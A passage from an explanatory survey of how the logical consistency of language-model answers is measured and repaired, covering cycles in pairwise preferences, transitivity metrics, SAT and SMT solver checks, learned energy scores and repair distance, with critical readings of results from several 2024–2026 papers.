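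Llama-3-8B did much worse on east–west than on north–south. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to mistakes many models make when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. But a model that always reversed these comparisons would produce a perfectly consistent mirror image of the map and score 0. The errors must therefore vary, either at random or with the order in which the question names the places. The paper could have separated these two cases by also reporting the share of pairs whose two answers conflict.

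### When the prompt supplies the facts

On the invented map, GPT-4o made no mistakes when the prompt gave the coordinates of every object. When the prompt gave only a chain of relations, each linking one object to the next, its east–west score was 72.7%. On the same task, DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.7% and o4-mini scored 0%.

These facts determine every correct answer, so by the paper's formula the scores are error rates. But the researchers probably divided the number of wrong answers by the 190 pairs here too, instead of by the 380 answers. Otherwise, GPT-4o's score of 72.7% would be far worse than guessing between east and west. Also, whenever a map score corresponds to a whole number of the 380 answers, that number is even, which would be a strange coincidence if they had divided by 380. If they divided by 190, GPT-4o got about 36% of the answers wrong, which is still bad for a model that only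 had to add up steps.

On kinship, o4-mini scored 1.96%, which fits two errors in 102 answers. GPT-4o scored 13.73% and DeepSeek-R1 9.80%. Most errors involved in-laws or a person's sex. For example, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

### Removing the contradictions

Lin and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the answers. One of them, the graph method, first finds groups of items in which you can follow arrows from any item to any other. Every cycle lies inside such a group, so arrows between groups can stay. Within each group, the program picks an order for the items and reverses the arrows that contradict it.

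The energy method gives each item a position *x* on a line. Every answer "i is before j" carries a penalty of max(0, 1 + *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ), which is zero only if j is at least one unit after i. The program shifts the positions in small steps to reduce the total penalty, then sorts the items by position. In a test that started with correct answers about US states and randomly reversed some of them, the method recovered nearly the whole order when few answers were reversed.

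The two methods rank the models very similarly, with an overall correlation of 0.982, which Lin and colleagues take as confirming both. The correlation does not show that either method comes close to the minimum. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 21.93% on works of art by the graph method and 18.95% by the energy method, so the graph method had removed more arrows than necessary. The energy method gave DeepSeek-V2-16B 112% on recent figures, above the supposed maximum. Reversing the order it produced would have cut the score to 88%. The sets of 20 items are small enough to calculate the minimum exactly, so approximations were unnecessary for them.

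A repaired set of answers can also be wrong. The researchers drew maps of the states from the models' repaired answers. GPT-4o's map resembled the real one, but Qwen2-7B's was close to random. Teaching a model the facts did not make its comparisons consistent either. After training on dates and coordinates, Llama-3-8B's factual accuracy on the states rose from 27% to 96%, but its inconsistency score changed by only 0.2 points.

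### Transitivity over small groups

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scores transitivity by sampling up to 1,000 groups of *K* items and reporting the share of groups without a cycle. Because the group size is fixed, scores for long and short lists are comparable.

The level that coin-tossing reaches depends strongly on *K*. Five items make ten pairs, which a model can answer in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and only 5! = 120 of these correspond to a ranking. A coin-tosser would therefore score 75% on groups of three but only 11.7% on groups of five. (The paper gives the number of ways as 2 to the power *K*, which is correct only for groups of three.)

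Liu and colleagues also measured two simpler properties. Commutativity is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same item when the question names the two in the opposite order. Negation invariance is the share for which its choice switches when the question asks for the worse item instead of the better one. They tested ten models on judging summaries, ranking documents by relevance and ordering events in short stories. A few of the results, in per cent, with transitivity over groups of five:

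| Model and task | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 95.1 | 59.9 | 51.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, documents | 92.5 | 55.5 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, documents | 89.9 | 85.3 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2, events | 93.8 | 91.9 | 91.1 |

Phi-3-mini appears to have a nearly perfect ranking of the documents, yet its answer changes on 44.5% of pairs when the order of the two is reversed. This may be because the study's published algorithm builds its graphs from each pair in one order only, with the item that comes earlier in the list named first. A model that always picks the item named first would rank everything in list order, without a single cycle, and so would score 100% for transitivity, even though it would also score 100% for inconsistency with Lin and colleagues' method.

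*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a third design, which gives a different result from the other two. Each pair is presented once, with its two items in random order, so a model that always picks the first item can't be told apart from one that picks at random.

| How the study asks about each pair | A model that always picks the first item looks |
|---|---|
| In both orders, counting both answers | as inconsistent as possible |
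| Once, in list order | perfectly transitive |
| Once, in random order | like a coin-tosser |

This casts doubt on a surprising result from Liu and colleagues. When they asked models to reason step by step before answering, transitivity fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other. They suggest that reasoning made models apply different standards to different pairs. But on the document task, reasoning also made nine of the ten models less sensitive to the order of the items. Some of the lost transitivity may therefore have come from models always favouring one position rather than from consistent judgements.

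Negation has become easier for newer models, at least in simple logic questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded each of 350 questions in several ways. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning was consistent on 98.6% of the negated versions and 93.8% of the contrapositives, but its consistency over whole families of rewordings was 86.6%.

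### Repair by ranking

Liu and colleagues used a ranking to clean a model's training data instead of its answers. They randomly reversed 10% of a set of human comparisons of summaries. They then scored each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and ranked the summaries by score. From the ranking they generated a new set of comparisons, which had no cycles and was about twice as large as the original. They call the method REPAIR and used it to train Llama-3-8B.

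| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired, with negated questions added | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the gain in transitivity came from simply training on comparisons, and the repair added another 3.5 points. Negation invariance improved only when the training data included negated questions, so improving the other kinds of consistency was not enough to improve this one. These scores are for the trained model's own answers, with no program correcting them afterwards.

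The paper also argues that more transitive models produce better rankings when a sorting program uses them to compare items, but the evidence is thin. Among five models, Mistral-7B had the second-highest transitivity but produced the worst ranking. Ranking quality was much more closely related to a model's agreement with people than to its transitivity.

In theory, removing cycles should correct errors, because a badly wrong answer tends to lie in more cycles than a correct one. Suppose a judge is right about each pair with probability *p*, and wrongly prefers one item to another that is really *d* places better. For each of the *d* − 1 items between them, two correct answers complete a cycle with the wrong one, so the error produces about (*d* − 1)*p*² cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) compares this with a correct arrow, which lies in at most about (*n* − 2)*p*(1 − *p*) cycles when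 there are *n* items. With 20 items, *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 11, the wrong arrow lies in about 8 cycles and a correct one in fewer than 2. But when the two items are neighbours, *d* is 1 and the first expression is zero, so cycles are poor at revealing mistakes between nearly equal items, which are probably the most common.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested this kind of repair with exact minimum feedback arc sets. Four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Compared with counting wins, repair raised agreement with the human ranking for one model, lowered it for another and left it unchanged for two. There was little to repair, since only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles when the models judged coherence, against the 25% expected if coin tosses had decided each comparison. The rate was much higher for some documents, reaching 30.4% for Mistral-Small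 on one of them.

### Results from 2026

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of preferences between long answers, reports violation rates for more capable judges: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples in which the judge's first two choices already rule out a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in half of the remaining triples, so the rates are not directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's.

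Pokharel and colleagues studied decisions about who should get housing or emergency care first. They used a measure by the statisticians Kendall and Smith that is easy to calculate. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item *i* that wins *s*ᵢ comparisons does this in *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2 triples. The number of cyclic triples is the total number of triples minus the sum of these counts over all items. The coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible.

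Of three small open models, Llama-3-8B had the highest ζ on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next. A model can therefore produce few cycles in one run and still rank people differently in another. The share of triples that formed cycles stayed roughly constant as the number of people grew. If the models had been inconsistent only when comparing people with very similar needs, that share should have fallen, because most triples in a large group contain people whose needs are far apart.

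The wording of the question can matter as much as the model. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked for preferences between numbers, in both orders and with 50 wordings. With "which one would you put first?", 0.2% of the arrows pointed backwards. With "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", a third did, which would be 67% on Lin and colleagues' doubled scale. The first wording may have prompted the model to sort the numbers by size. A model can be very consistent when a question suggests an obvious rule, even one unrelated to preference.

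Moral choices are less likely to come with such a rule. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two violations was worse, without letting them reason first. Each of 12 sets of questions compared seven moral values. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, a single ranking of the values matched the model's more likely choice on every pair. Random choices would fit a single ranking in about one set in 400, so the models were far more consistent than chance. GPT-5.2 had the most sets that fit a single ranking, with 10 out of 12.

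Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. One of Grok's rankings was almost completely reversed, as one would expect if position had decided many of the answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and these four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

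Pooling answers can also create cycles. Suppose a model ranks three jokes A, B, C on one occasion, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the third. Each ranking is consistent, but when they are pooled, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) think something similar happens in language models. They repeatedly gave seven open-weight models the same comparisons on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the cycles, even when the wording and order of the question were fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better, although Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for every subject except jokes. A cycle in pooled answers may therefore mean that the model switches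 between consistent rankings.

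## Whether a whole set of answers can be true together

Broken rules and cycles both show that a set of answers cannot all be true, but their number depends on how the experimenter wrote the rules or posed the questions. The satisfiability score is stricter and does not count them. The experimenter groups the questions into sets, and the score is the share of sets in which the model's answers can all be true together under the hard constraints.

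The whale model's six answers fail the test under every list of whale rules given so far, because those lists are logically equivalent. Adding duplicates, contrapositives or derived rules to a list doesn't change whether the answers can be true together. It did change the consistency score based on the violation rate, which ranged from 0 to 0.67 for the same answers, depending on the list.

The score doesn't measure how inconsistent the answers are. A zoologist who gets everything right except *fish* fails just as the whale model does, and one mistake among five hundred answers can make the whole set fail. Wrong answers can also pass. A model that denies all six whale statements passes, and so does someone who thinks the whale is a fish.

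### How a solver reaches a verdict

If some statements in the graph have no answer, we need a SAT (satisfiability) solver to decide whether the answers can all be true together. The solver takes a list of clauses and either finds truth values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. To test a model, we enter each rule as a clause and each answer as a clause with a single alternative.

Suppose the whale model had answered only three questions, accepting *mammal* and *animal* and rejecting *breathes air*. The solver works through the consequences:

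1. *Mammal* is true, so the clause "not mammal, or lungs" can hold only if *lungs* is true.
2. *Lungs* is true, so "not lungs, or breathes air" can hold only if *breathes air* is true.
3. The model answered that *breathes air* is false, so no truth values satisfy every clause.

The conflict depends on an intermediate step, *lungs*, that nobody asked the model about. The violation rate did not count this conflict until we added the derived rule *mammal → breathes air* to the list. A solver chains the rules itself, so it does not need the derived rule to be listed.

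When no clause forces the next step, the solver guesses a value for one statement, follows the consequences, and tries the other value if it runs into a conflict. Modern solvers also store the combination of values behind each conflict, much as de Kleer's system stored nogoods, so they never try it again. Satisfiability is NP-hard, like finding the fewest arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. In the worst case the work can double with each extra statement, but sets of five or ten answers are far too small for this to matter.

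If the answers are satisfiable, the solver returns truth values that anyone can check. If they are not, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a group of clauses that already conflict with each other. In the example, the core consists of the answers on *mammal* and *breathes air* together with rules 6 and 9. It does not include the answer on *animal*.

Checking answers about times and quantities needs a related program, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which combines this search with arithmetic. Suppose a model answers that meeting A starts at 9 or later, A lasts two hours, meeting B starts by 10, and A ends before B starts. The solver finds that the four answers cannot all be true, because the first two imply that A ends at 11 or later.

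A solver can also determine whether a statement follows from a set of premises. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes the two tests this requires, one with the statement added to the premises and one with its negation added.

| Premises with the statement | Premises with its negation | The statement is |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | entailed |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | contradicted |
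| satisfiable | satisfiable | undetermined |

If both tests come out unsatisfiable, the premises contradict each other.

### Longer sets fail more often

If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every answer in a set of five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

| Answers in the set | All correct at 80% accuracy | All correct at 95% accuracy |
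|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% |

Correct answers can always be true together, so the satisfiability score is at least the share of sets that are entirely correct. It can be higher, because some wrong answers are also compatible with the rest. How much higher depends on the constraints, and with no constraints between the statements, every set of answers would be satisfiable. Of the 64 ways to answer the six whale questions, 13 satisfy all nine rules, so a model that answers by tossing a coin gives satisfiable answers 20% of the time. A model with 80% accuracy and independent errors gets all six answers right 26% of the time, but its answers are satisfiable 38% of the time.

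Scores from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. If 60% of a model's sets are satisfiable and an experimenter joins unrelated sets in pairs, only about 36% of the larger sets will be satisfiable, even though no answer has changed. A report of a satisfiability score needs to include the size of the sets and, ideally, the score that random answers would get.

In practice, a model's errors are seldom independent. A model that has learned a coherent but false view, such as that whales are fish, makes several errors that are consistent with each other. These raise the satisfiability of its answers without making them more accurate.

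### Why smaller checks are not enough

In the train example, any two of the three sentences can be true together, but not all three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that much larger sets of this kind exist. The proof colours the points of a network, but the same argument works with rooms.

Suppose *N* people are staying in a house with *N* − 1 rooms, and for every two people there is a claim that they are in different rooms. This makes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 claims. Any two of the claims can be true together, because two rooms are enough to separate both pairs. But all the claims together would require *N* rooms, so at least one must be false. With three people and two rooms, any two of the three claims rule out the third.

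Checking larger groups of claims does not solve the problem. Suppose five people are staying in four rooms, and for each pair there is a claim that the two are in different rooms. These ten claims can't all be true, but any nine can, because the two people in the dropped claim can share a room while the other three have their own. A checker that examined every group of nine would therefore miss the inconsistency.

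Checking each half of the set separately fails for the same reason. If either half is unsatisfiable, the whole set is too, but two satisfiable halves may contradict each other.

He and colleagues also describe a chain in which every claim matters. Picture a row of lamps. Each claim is either "this lamp is in the same state as the one before it" or "this lamp is in the opposite state", and a final claim is that the last lamp is in the same state as the first. In symbols, the claims are

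*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ ⊕ *x*ᵢ for *i* = 1 to *N*, and *z*ₙ₊₁ = *z*₁ (with *n* = *N*),

where *z* is 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for one that is off, *x*ᵢ is 1 for "opposite" and 0 for "same", and ⊕ means "change the state if *x*ᵢ is 1". Going along the row, the state changes once for each "opposite". It can return to where it started only if the number of opposites is even. Changing any one claim from "same" to "opposite", or the other way round, therefore reverses the verdict on the whole set.

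This problem is easy for a SAT solver. The solver assumes that the first lamp is on and works through the claims. If that leads to a contradiction, it assumes that the lamp is off. The problem may be very hard for a judge that reads the claims and forms an overall impression. If the judge misreads each claim 1% of the time, its verdict on fifty claims is right only about 68% of the time, because any odd number of misreadings reverses the result. He and colleagues cite earlier research showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have difficulty with functions like this one. They caution that this research does not directly limit what a language model can do as a judge.

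### Contradictions across a case file

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used solvers to score and repair sets of answers. They built 390 case files, each a short list of premises about a situation such as a schedule, a set of access rules or an investigation. The case files came with 2,450 sets of related questions, averaging 5.1 questions each. For each question, the model had to say whether the case file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it unknown.

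The program treats "entailed" as a commitment to the statement being true and "contradicted" as a commitment to it being false. "Unknown" adds no commitment. A set passes if the premises and all the commitments can hold together. In one example, a model answers that two meetings can overlap and later that no overlap exceeds the room's capacity, although the premises imply that this one would.

Salla and colleagues define four measures for a set as a whole:

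- **Set consistency** is the satisfiability score, the share of sets whose final answers can all be true.
- **Prefix consistency** takes the answers in order and gives the share of steps at which the answers so far are satisfiable.
- **Revision cost** is the average number of commitments that must change to make the set satisfiable.
- **Contradiction density** is the share of steps at which a satisfiable set becomes unsatisfiable.

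For instance, if a set of five answers first becomes unsatisfiable at the fourth, its set consistency is 0, its prefix consistency is 3/5 and its contradiction density is 1/5.

The repair system runs a solver after every answer. If the new answer makes the set unsatisfiable, the solver returns a core, and the program shows the language model which commitments conflict. The model can then revise the new answer, weaken the commitment drawn from it, or withdraw earlier commitments. The program prefers working repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier commitments. After two failed attempts, it drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

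The researchers ran the full comparison on five open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had the best results:

| Method | Accuracy | Set consistency | Prefix consistency | Revision cost | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 attempts | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
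| Solver check | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

The other four models started between 0.46 and 0.55 and reached 0.88 to 0.92 after repair. Averaged over the five models, the solver check alone raised set consistency from 0.52 to 0.84. Asking the model to try again raised the average to 0.88, and showing the model the core raised it to 0.91.

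In the first row, 44% of DeepSeek-R1's sets were unsatisfiable at the end, and these sets account for the difference between 0.56 and the prefix consistency of 0.70. In a failing set of five answers, the first conflict therefore comes at about the second or third answer.

Majority voting gave the highest accuracy but hardly improved set consistency, because it chooses each answer separately without checking that the answers fit together. A repaired set can be satisfiable and still contain wrong answers. At an accuracy of 0.85, 94% of repaired sets are satisfiable, but only about 44% would be entirely correct if errors were independent. Around half of the repaired sets would then contain at least one mistake that does not lower the score.

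A high satisfiability score is expected when a solver enforces satisfiability. The change in accuracy is more informative because the solver has no access to the correct labels. Check and repair was four or five points more accurate than direct answers on all five models, which suggests that conflicts help to locate errors. However, step-by-step reasoning alone came within one point of the same accuracy every time.

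### Which mistakes the solver can catch

The three labels don't expose the model to equal risk.

| Correct label | Model's answer | Effect on the set |
|---|---|---|
| entailed | contradicted | always unsatisfiable |
| contradicted | entailed | always unsatisfiable |
| entailed or contradicted | unknown | none |
| unknown | entailed or contradicted | unsatisfiable only in combination with other answers |

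In each of the first two rows, the answer alone contradicts the case file, so a solver could catch the error without looking at any other answer. Two answers that are each compatible with the case file can conflict only if the file leaves both statements open and the model takes a position on both. Salla and colleagues conclude from their results that many failures are contradictions between answers rather than isolated errors. Set consistency alone can't establish this, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure. Testing each answer separately against the premises would have shown how many failures appear only when the answers are combined.

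As the third row shows, a model can raise its score by answering "unknown" to everything, which gives a set consistency of 1 and a revision cost of 0. Salla and colleagues say their system does not do this, because "unknown" makes up 17–19% of answers with or without the solver. They also find that the solver check raises DeepSeek-R1's F1 on the "unknown" label from 0.60 to 0.69, so the model was often correct when it switched to "unknown".

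However, the steady share of "unknown" answers is hard to reconcile with how the system works. According to the paper, the version without repair falls back to "unknown" when an answer causes a conflict. In the comparison that reports the share, this version raised DeepSeek-R1's set consistency from 0.62 to 0.92, so at least one answer must have changed to "unknown" in 30% of the sets. With about five answers per set, the share of "unknown" should have risen by at least six percentage points, but it rose by one, from 18% to 19%. For Qwen2.5-72B, set consistency also rose by 0.30, but the share stayed at 17%.

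A system that always falls back in this way starts from satisfiable premises and drops every commitment that would cause a conflict. It should therefore also never end with an unsatisfiable set, and its set consistency should be 1, not 0.88 or 0.92. Errors in translating answers into logic might account for some of the difference.

### Other figures that do not fit

Adding answers to an unsatisfiable set cannot make it satisfiable. So unless the program withdraws something, a set can become unsatisfiable only once, and contradiction density should be roughly the share of failing sets divided by the number of answers per set. The reported densities for the system with repair are eight to ten times higher.

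| Type of case file | Number | Answers per set | Set consistency | Density expected | Density reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 120 | 5.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Times and schedules | 100 | 4.8 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Policies and rules | 80 | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Underspecified cases | 90 | 5.1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The reported figures most likely include conflicts that the system detected and then repaired, which would fit the paper's estimate of about 0.3 repair calls per question. If so, the two columns measure different things. The density describes how often conflicts arise during the process, while set consistency describes the finished answers.

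Revision cost raises a similar problem. Correcting every wrong answer always makes a set satisfiable, so the smallest repair can't change more answers than the model got wrong. With direct answers, DeepSeek-R1 got 20% wrong, or about one per set, but its revision cost was 1.9. Averaging over only the failing sets would explain the 1.9. It would not explain the cost of 0.3 after repair, because every failing set needs at least one change. Perhaps the measure counts commitments rather than answers, since the program can draw several commitments from one answer.

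The baselines also vary within the paper. In the main comparison, DeepSeek-R1 without a solver has an accuracy of 0.80 and a set consistency of 0.56. In the comparison that reports the share of "unknown", the same model has an accuracy of 0.68 and a set consistency of 0.62. The revision cost after the solver check is 0.6 in one comparison and 1.8 in the other. The paper does not explain these differences. Both comparisons show a large gain in set consistency, so the gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

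The reference labels are also in some doubt. The paper says at one point that solvers verified all of them, and at another that solvers verified a sample of 50 case files, while the labels for the other 340 relied on agreement between three human annotators. In the sample, the solver results matched the annotators' labels every time.

### A score learned from examples

A solver needs answers and constraints in logical form. Song and colleagues trained a network to judge the consistency of sets of ordinary sentences directly. Their system, SC-Energy, is built on RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. It reads all the sentences of a set in random order and returns one number, the energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. It classifies a set as consistent if the energy is below a threshold the researchers chose on separate data.

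The training compares sets. For a consistent set *C* and an inconsistent set *I*, the penalty is

max(0, *E*(*C*) − *E*(*I*) + α),

where *E* is the energy and α is a small margin, which Song and colleagues set to 0.01. The penalty is zero once the inconsistent set's energy exceeds the consistent set's by at least the margin. If the energies are 0.300 for *C* and 0.304 for *I*, the gap is too small and the penalty is 0.006, so training pushes the two energies further apart.

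The researchers also merged sets and trained the network on eight kinds of comparison. Six compare a consistent set with an inconsistent one. The other two teach the network degrees of inconsistency. Merging two inconsistent sets should give a higher energy than one of them has alone, and adding a consistent set to an inconsistent one should lower its energy.

They built two datasets for the purpose. Set-LConVQA takes questions and answers from Ray and colleagues' ConVQA and leaves out the pictures. In a consistent set, a desk is brown and not pink. Changing one answer so that the desk is also pink makes the set inconsistent. Set-SNLI starts from pairs of sentences such as "a couple walk hand in hand down a street" and "a couple is walking together", where the first entails the second. A language model wrote the negations, and the researchers combined the sentences by logical rules. For example,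 one inconsistent set amounts to these three claims:

- If the couple hold hands as they walk, they are walking together.
- The couple hold hands as they walk, or they are walking together, or both.
- The couple are not walking together.

The last two sentences imply that the couple hold hands as they walk, and the first then implies that they are walking together. Sets in both datasets contain about 3.5 items on average. The researchers also merged up to four of these sets to make larger ones for the test.

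The scores below are again macro-F1. Calling every set inconsistent scores 0.416. GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, were given a few worked examples and reasoned step by step before judging whether a set was consistent.

| Judge | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| o3-mini, pair by pair | 0.908 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
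| o3-mini, whole set | 0.974 | 0.919 |
| SC-Energy, trained on Set-LConVQA | 0.987 | 0.432 |
| SC-Energy, trained on Set-SNLI | 0.508 | 0.981 |
| SC-Energy, trained on both | 0.969 | 0.941 |

The results for o3-mini help separate the two weaknesses of pairwise checking. On Set-LConVQA, where every contradiction is visible in some pair, o3-mini did far better than GPT-4o, presumably because it raised fewer false alarms. On Set-SNLI, where some contradictions are not visible in any pair, it scored only 0.655 when checking pairs, compared with 0.919 when it read the whole set.

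Training a small network on pairs did not help either. The pairwise version of the energy model reached at most 0.697 on Set-LConVQA and 0.563 on Set-SNLI. Song and colleagues found that pairwise checking by their trained models worked best when they called a set inconsistent only if the models flagged more than roughly 20% to 40% of its pairs, even though a single contradictory pair is logically enough to make a set inconsistent.

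Set size also causes a problem when a judge reads the whole set. The next table gives the percentage of consistent Set-SNLI sets that each judge accepted.

| Consistent sets merged | GPT-4o | o3-mini | SC-Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 46.5 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| 4 | 29.0 | 92.0 | 95.7 |

GPT-4o's acceptance rate for four merged sets is close to 0.74⁴, or 30%, which is the rate we would expect if it had an independent chance of a false alarm on each set. Some of these rejections may have been correct. The researchers assume that merging consistent sets produces a consistent set, but a sentence such as "No couple is walking together" could contradict a sentence from another set. The much higher acceptance rates for o3-mini suggest that such contradictions were uncommon.

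### What a learned verdict gains and loses

The main gain is that nobody has to write the rules or translate the sentences. Translation is a source of error for solvers, because a solver's verdict is certain only for the formulas it receives, which may not match the original sentences. Salla and colleagues had a language model convert its own answers into logic, and human checkers judged about 93% of the conversions correct. If that rate applies to each answer independently, only about 68% of sets with five or so answers are free of translation errors. The researchers report that in their sample these errors led the program to fall back to "unknown" rather than give a false verdict.

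A learned score can also help to find the mistake. Song and colleagues asked each judge to pick out the inconsistent answers in Set-LConVQA, merging up to four sets as before. They used only sets of four or more answers, in which removing exactly one answer from an inconsistent set restores consistency. SC-Energy picked out exactly the right answers in 92.3% of cases, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for o3-mini. An ordinary classifier with the same small network, trained only on the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent", did so in 78.4%. The classifier was nearly as good as SC-Energy at judging whether a set was consistent, scoring 0.985 and 0.973 on the datasets it had trained on. The contrastive training therefore seems to matter mostly for locating errors.

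SC-Energy's main disadvantage compared with a solver is that it generalizes less well. When trained only on Set-LConVQA, it scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, barely better than labeling every set inconsistent. Further training that included 200 examples from Set-SNLI raised the score to 0.727. A solver doesn't have this problem, because the meaning of a clause doesn't depend on its subject matter.

The weakness also shows on answers a model has actually given. GPT-4o answered questions like the one about polar bears, and 51.1% of its sets of answers were consistent. Song and colleagues compared SC-Energy with GPT-4o's own judgement of these answers.

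| Judge | Consistent sets recognised | Inconsistent sets recognised | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 39.2% | 59.9% |
| SC-Energy | 81.9% | 54.8% | 68.7% |

SC-Energy was the better of the two, but it missed almost half of the inconsistent sets. A researcher would have estimated GPT-4o's consistency at about 64% using SC-Energy's verdicts and about 70% using GPT-4o's own. These errors are larger than many of the differences between models that a consistency score is supposed to measure.

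A learned score can also conflict with the logic of satisfiability. Adding answers to a contradictory set can't make it consistent, but SC-Energy is trained to give an inconsistent set a lower energy when consistent sentences are added. Enough of these sentences might bring the energy below the threshold, and the set would then pass despite its contradiction. The energy can't be used to count errors either, because the researchers intended it to rise as a perfectly consistent set grows.

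## The smallest number of answers that must change

Repair distance is the smallest number of answers that must change to make the whole set satisfiable under the hard constraints. A satisfiable set has a repair distance of 0, and the answers of a zoologist who gets only *fish* wrong have a repair distance of 1. Repair distance therefore distinguishes a set that needs one change from a set that needs fifty, while a satisfiability check gives the same result for both. The minimum feedback arc set applies the same idea to orderings, and Salla and colleagues' revision cost applies it to case files.

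Changing an answer can mean reversing it or withdrawing it. For true/false answers, the smallest number of changes needed is the same either way. If reversing certain answers makes a set satisfiable, withdrawing them does too, because the other answers can still all be true together. Conversely, suppose *k* is the smallest number of answers that must be withdrawn. After withdrawing *k* such answers, some assignment of truth values obeys the rules and agrees with every remaining answer. It must disagree with every withdrawn answer, since any answer it agreed with could have been kept. Reversing the same *k* answers therefore produces this assignment.

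The smallest number of deletions and the smallest number of edits needed for consistency can differ when an answer has more than two possible values. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* describes a table of five airports with contradictory entries for country and continent. Deleting three rows makes the table consistent, but correcting it takes four edits, because one of the rows contains two errors.

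### Minimal conflicts and hitting sets

To find the smallest repair by hand, we can start by listing the minimal conflicts. If we treat all nine whale rules as hard, the model's answers contain six such conflicts.

| Minimal conflict | Reason |
|---|---|
| mammal, fish | nothing is both |
| gills, lungs | nothing has both |
| lungs, not breathing air | whatever has lungs breathes air |
| mammal, not breathing air | mammals have lungs, so they breathe air |
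| fish, lungs | fish have gills, so they have no lungs |
| mammal, gills | mammals have lungs, so they have no gills |

A repair must change at least one answer in every minimal conflict, because a conflict left unchanged is still a contradiction. Withdrawing one answer from each minimal conflict is also enough to make the rest consistent. If the remaining answers still contradicted each other, we could keep removing answers until removing any other would end the contradiction. The answers left would then be a minimal conflict from which nothing had been withdrawn, which is impossible because we withdrew an answer from every one.

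A hitting set contains at least one member of every group in a collection. Repair distance is therefore the size of the smallest hitting set of the minimal conflicts. *On the Measure of Conflicts* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2010) credits this link between conflicts and repairs to a 1987 paper by Raymond Reiter.

The whale model's answers need at least two changes, because the conflicts {mammal, fish} and {gills, lungs} share no answer. Changing *mammal* and *lungs* is enough, because every conflict contains one or the other. No other pair of answers covers all six conflicts, so this is the only repair with two changes. The model's repair distance of 2 is again worse than chance, since answering the same six questions by coin toss would give an average distance of about 1.2. The worst possible answers have a distance of 3.

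### Fewest changes and the truth

Reversing *mammal* and *lungs* turns the whale into a consistent fish, with only *animal* answered correctly.

| Answers | Changes | Satisfiable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0 | no | 3 of 6 |
| *mammal* and *lungs* reversed | 2 | yes | 1 of 6 |
| *fish*, *gills* and *breathes air* reversed | 3 | yes | 6 of 6 |

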